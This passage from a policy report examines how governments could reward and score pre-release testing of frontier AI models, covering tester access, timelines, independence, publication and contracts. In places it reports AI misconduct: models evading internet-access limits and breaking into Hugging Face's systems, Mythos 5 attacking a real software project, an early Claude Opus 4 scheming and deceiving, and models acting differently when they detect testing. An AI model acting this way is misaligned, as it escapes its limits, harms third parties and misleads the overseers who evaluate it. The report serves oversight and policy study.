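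Developers value government customers for more than immediate income. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their AI for $1. They presumably hoped that officials would get used to their products and pay more later, and that other customers would notice. A developer with those hopes might accept more testing than its current contracts alone would justify.

The much larger figure in the last row of the table depends on other companies. Hegseth's ban would have made every military contractor choose between working with the Pentagon and working with Anthropic, even on projects unrelated to defense. Anthropic expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar customers. A government could similarly strengthen a testing condition by requiring its contractors to use only tested models in their government work. Judge Lin's ruling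 suggests that officials would need clear legal authority to extend such a requirement to contractors' private business.

### Whether private buyers follow

A purchasing condition would matter more if private companies copied it. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel found evidence of such copying in a 2014 study of California cities that required their own new buildings to meet a green standard called LEED. Private builders in those cities also adopted the standard more often than builders in comparable cities, and more local professionals trained in it, so the cities had helped create expertise that private builders could use. AI testing is different because the developer tests the model once and every customer gets the same product. Private buyers would benefit from the government's condition without copying it, unless the developer made a separate version for the government.

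Several security executives expected the June 2026 order to influence private buyers anyway. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, Trevor Horwitz of TrustNet said that taking part could become an unofficial requirement, and that he expected large developers to handle the process more easily than small ones. Lisa Falzone of Athena Security thought a federal review could become "a meaningful trust signal in procurement." These are predictions, and both executives work for companies that sell security products or services.

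Private buyers reacted when the government turned against Anthropic. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the ban, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Even after Judge Lin's ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Anthropic also warned investors about the problem, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026).

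Most of these customers were probably protecting their own government business rather than adopting the Pentagon's opinion of Claude. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between March and the middle of the year, so private buyers as a whole did not abandon it. Judge Lin blocked the ban within a month, so the effect of a longer ban is unknown. The episode suggests that companies pay attention to a government's purchasing decisions mainly when they threaten their own contracts. A testing condition would probably spread first among contractors, and much more slowly among companies that sell nothing to the government.

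## How deep the testing goes

A government that wants to reward testing with contracts, legal protection or praise has to decide what counts as a test. It can easily check whether a developer signed an agreement, but a signature shows little about what the testers were able to do. Five features of the testing show more: how much access the testers had to the model, how much time they had before release, how freely they chose the tests, whether their findings were published, and how those findings affected the release.

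| Feature | Weak version | Strong version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Testers use the product with its safeguards on | Testers also get a version without safeguards, can train it further, and can read about its defenses |
| Time | A few days just before launch | At least 20 business days, with time to repeat tests |
| Independence | The developer chooses the tests | Testers choose the tests and answer to neither the developer nor political officials |
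| Publication | The public learns only that a test took place | Testers publish their methods, access and results, leaving out dangerous details |
| Effect on release | The developer receives advice | The developer must fix serious problems before it releases the model |

### Access to the model

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model by depth. With black-box access, testers can only send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and lets them fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples they choose. White-box access lets them read and change all of the model's internal calculations. Charnock and colleagues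 knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

Safeguards matter even for black-box tests, because a model that refuses to explain how to make nerve gas may or may not be able to. Testers can find out with a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. NIST says CAISI "frequently" gets models with fewer safeguards, which implies that it sometimes doesn't.

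Grey-box access helps testers find rare behavior by letting them see the model's word probabilities. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who asks 100 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. With the word probabilities, the tester can calculate the odds of that answer directly. Fine-tuning the model shows testers what a criminal might get out of it after stealing it and training away its refusals.

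Testers also need information about the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with basic information is enough to test a minor update, while a big jump in capability calls for grey-box access and more detailed information. They think developers could provide this deeper access and information today without serious security risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have already shared details of their safeguards with both government institutes. Companies are less open about their own test results. When the private evaluator METR tested an OpenAI model, for example, OpenAI assured METR that the evaluator's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones.

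Even deep access to a finished model can come too late to prevent harm. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that during internal testing, OpenAI's models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test scheduled for the weeks before launch could not have prevented that. The paper recommends giving independent evaluators access to a developer's staff, documents and internal systems, similar to an employee's. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. The early trials were short, used few evaluators and covered only a small part of a company's internal activity.

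### Time before release

The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as the minimum for most outside evaluations. Testers have often had much less time. UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders rarely get access more than a few weeks before a launch.

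In one to three weeks, testers can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, build the software tools a model needs to show its full ability, or repeat a test that went wrong. Hurried testers may miss a danger or overestimate one. Developers have had good reason to worry about false alarms since the Fable 5 shutdown, so they may benefit from giving testers some extra time.

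The May draft of President Trump's executive order had a 90-day review, or about 64 business days. The signed order allows at most 30 days, or about 21 business days, which is about as long as the shortest review the European code normally recommends. A developer could also offer the government three days and stay within the order's terms.

Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR called the shorter window "a minor win for the tech industry." PBS News' *Trump signs executive order* suggested that a longer period might have seemed too burdensome in a competitive industry. If each week of delay cost a developer $90 million, as in the earlier estimate for Anthropic, a 90-day delay would cost about $1.2 billion and a 30-day delay about $390 million.

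The actual delay should be shorter, because government testers can work while the developer finishes its own checks. Levi and colleagues advised developers to consider building the 30 days into their release schedules. But a developer that submits a model early may keep changing it, so testers could spend four weeks on a version that customers never use and then need a few more days with the final one. Extra weeks also help only if the testers have enough staff to use them, which is doubtful for CAISI given its small budget.

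### Who chooses the tests

*FLARE-AI* (2026) describes a range of independence among testers, from a developer's own staff, to contractors it hires, to outsiders with no ties to it. CAISI and UK AISI are close to the independent end because taxpayers fund them and they have designed their own attacks on models. But they need a developer's permission to see an unreleased model, which may make them careful not to offend it.

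Governments can restrict testers too. In September 2026 the White House's cyber office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the first time UK AISI had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

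The British could still test these models later, but the request showed that UK AISI's access depends on the American government as well as on the companies. If the Americans use up most of the time before a launch, the British may have too little left to influence the launch. CAISI also faces political pressure. Former officials say the White House asked CAISI staff to report to it informally.

Under the framework the administration completed in August 2026, federal agencies write the benchmarks, and the developer cannot choose easier ones. But Stanciuc reports that the tests measure only hacking ability. A model that was unremarkable at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses could fall outside the framework. CAISI's separate agreements cover a wider range of dangers.

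### What the public learns

UK AISI has published some findings that a developer would rather not advertise. After Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test in July 2026, the institute investigated why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model often attacked in simulated repeats of the incident, even where it stated, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in other developers' models. In general, results are harder to interpret when a model recognizes that it is being tested, because it may behave differently elsewhere.

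The American record is thinner. In December 2024 CAISI's predecessor and UK AISI published a joint report on their tests of OpenAI's o1 model before its release. NIST's announcement of May 2026 did not list the models that CAISI had evaluated or the results. Nobody outside the process can read the August framework, let alone the findings it produces. Shortly before the White House showed it to companies, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its standards for evaluating models, according to Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*

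Publishing a full report on a weak safeguard would help attackers, but disclosing how long a test lasted and what kind of access the testers had would reveal nothing dangerous.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 shows how silence about testing can cause trouble for a developer. Google released the model as a preview without a safety report, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) described two weeks later in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google published the report in April. On April 28 it added a mention of "third party external testers" but did not name them, according to PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*.

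That August, PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. They accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and other companies had signed in Seoul in 2024, and called this "a troubling breach of trust." They complained that Google had published the report late, given too little detail about outside testing, and not disclosed whether governments had taken part.

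Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It told Fortune that outsiders, including UK AISI, rigorously check the safety of its models, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception." But it also confirmed to TIME that it had not given UK AISI access to the model before release. Both statements can be true if UK AISI tested the model after release.

The parliamentarians had a stronger case on disclosure than on testing. Under the Seoul commitments, companies were to explain how, "if at all," outsiders such as governments help assess their models. Google could therefore have skipped government testing before release without breaking the commitments, as long as it disclosed this. Instead, it had declined for months to tell reporters whether any government had tested the model. The complaint about the late report is weaker, because the commitments set no deadline for publication. Still, people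 were already using the preview, so they were exposed to any risks it carried before they could read about them.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced an expanded partnership with UK AISI. The criticism may have encouraged this, but Google had other reasons to want the institute's help and did not link the partnership to the criticism. If UK AISI had routinely published the date it received each model, the parliamentarians would not have needed to ask.

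### The exemption for open-weight models

The August framework leaves out American open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that only the makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability are expected to volunteer them for testing. His sources expected this to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. They also warned that a company and the White House could disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means.

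Open-weight models arguably need testing before release more than closed ones do. When CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI could fix them for every user within a day. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot fix or withdraw their copies, and users can remove the safeguards.

There are also reasons for the exemption. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that open models strengthen security because more people can use them for defense. The best open models have generally been less capable than the best closed ones, so a threshold based on ability might have excluded most of them anyway. Testers can also download an open model once it is released and examine it as deeply as they like without asking the developer. CAISI did this with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and published a critical evaluation in September 2025. Such tests give testers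 excellent access and independence but come too late to affect the release.

Open-weight models are exempt for now, but Xinhua reported that they could face review later if they made a breakthrough in capability. Until then, a developer that wants to avoid the framework has a small extra reason to publish its weights, but the testing is voluntary and publishing would mean giving away a product worth billions.

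### Releases that changed

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can delay a launch. Trump's June executive order gives nobody that power, although some administration officials had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI," according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Testers can change a release only by persuading the developer or alarming officials who have other powers.

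OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back from wide release for about two weeks at the government's request, the clearest case of a delay during a voluntary review. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reported that Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer." No published test result explains the request, so the delay is stronger evidence of official pressure than of what a test found.

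Other cases offer less evidence that voluntary testing changes a release. Fable 5 went off the market because of a compulsory order and a discovery by Amazon's researchers. Forlini reported that Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July 2026, but mentioned no resulting delay or change. Anthropic at first limited Mythos 5.1 to American organizations and said it was working with the government to expand access, but it had also restricted earlier Mythos models.

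A private test provides a better example of a finding that mattered. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it. Anthropic published the finding and the advice in the model's system card, and released a later version in which it said the problem was largely fixed. Apollo had no power over the release either, but it tested the model early enough for Anthropic to keep working on it.

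No CAISI or UK AISI finding is publicly known to have delayed a launch by itself. The institutes' main documented effect has been on safeguards, which OpenAI and Anthropic repaired after joint testing. Some delays may have gone unreported, since a developer can move an unannounced launch date without telling anyone.

### Scoring current practice

The scores below compare what is publicly known about each arrangement with the weak and strong versions of the five features. "Medium" means the arrangement has part of the strong version.

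| Feature | CAISI | UK AISI | August 2026 framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Medium to strong; often gets models with fewer safeguards | Strong in its best-documented work; has also seen filter scores and internal documents | Unknown |
| Time | Unknown; no announced minimum | Varies from under a week to several months | Medium; up to 30 days, but no minimum |
| Independence | Medium; designs tests but faces political pressure | Medium; designs tests but can lose access | Medium; agencies write the benchmarks, but the White House oversees the process |
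| Publication | Weak; few results on American models before release | Medium; publishes some critical findings | Weak; the terms are secret |
| Effect on release | Weak; gives advice | Weak; gives advice | Weak on paper; officials help choose early users |

The last entry may understate the framework's influence. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gao that it amounts to "soft compliance," because a company can't realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone found a danger afterward. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that officials could use their say over who gets early access against companies they dislike, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive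 order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. This influence would give the tests greater consequences, but it wouldn't make them more rigorous.

### What could pay for each feature

Each feature has a different drawback for the developer. Access exposes secrets, since testers who see a model's word probabilities, for instance, may be able to work out details of its design. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the model on its own servers and letting testers reach it through a controlled connection. Each week of testing costs the developer money, whatever the tests find. Independent testers may ask questions the developer would have avoided, and publication hurts the developer mainly when the results are bad.

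The power to hold up a release costs a developer sales only when testers find something serious. If there is a 10 percent chance of a four-week hold, and each week costs $90 million, the expected cost is $36 million. An extra week of testing that always delayed the launch would cost $90 million. Developers may still prefer the extra week because they can plan for it and fear that officials would abuse a power to stop releases.

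| Feature | Main cost to the developer | Incentive that could pay for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Leaks and staff time | Technical information, since testers who see more find more flaws |
| Time | Lost sales | Government contracts that require a minimum number of days |
| Independence | Findings it did not expect | Reputation, since buyers have little reason to trust tests the developer chose |
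| Publication | Bad publicity and evidence for lawsuits | Reputation, for developers with good results; official recognition that lists the terms of each test |
| Effect on release | Control over the launch date | A regulatory threat aimed at one model, or a safe harbor that requires repairs |

Most of these incentives do not yet encourage deeper testing. No government contract is known to require a minimum number of testing days, no safe harbor rewards repairs, and official announcements leave out the terms of each test. Technical information already encourages deeper access, which may be why access scores highest.

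Paying for only one feature could waste the money. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers with only a few days can't use a large stack of internal documents. Better access can partly make up for a short deadline, because word probabilities let testers reach a reliable answer with fewer attempts. But extra time can't let a black-box tester see everything that white-box methods could reveal. An agency that demanded the strong version of all five features at once might lose participants, as the participation paradox predicts, unless it offered much more in return.

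Pressure on a single company is the only incentive so far that has clearly delayed a launch. It delayed GPT-5.6 by two weeks but did not lead to published test results, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay made the model any safer.
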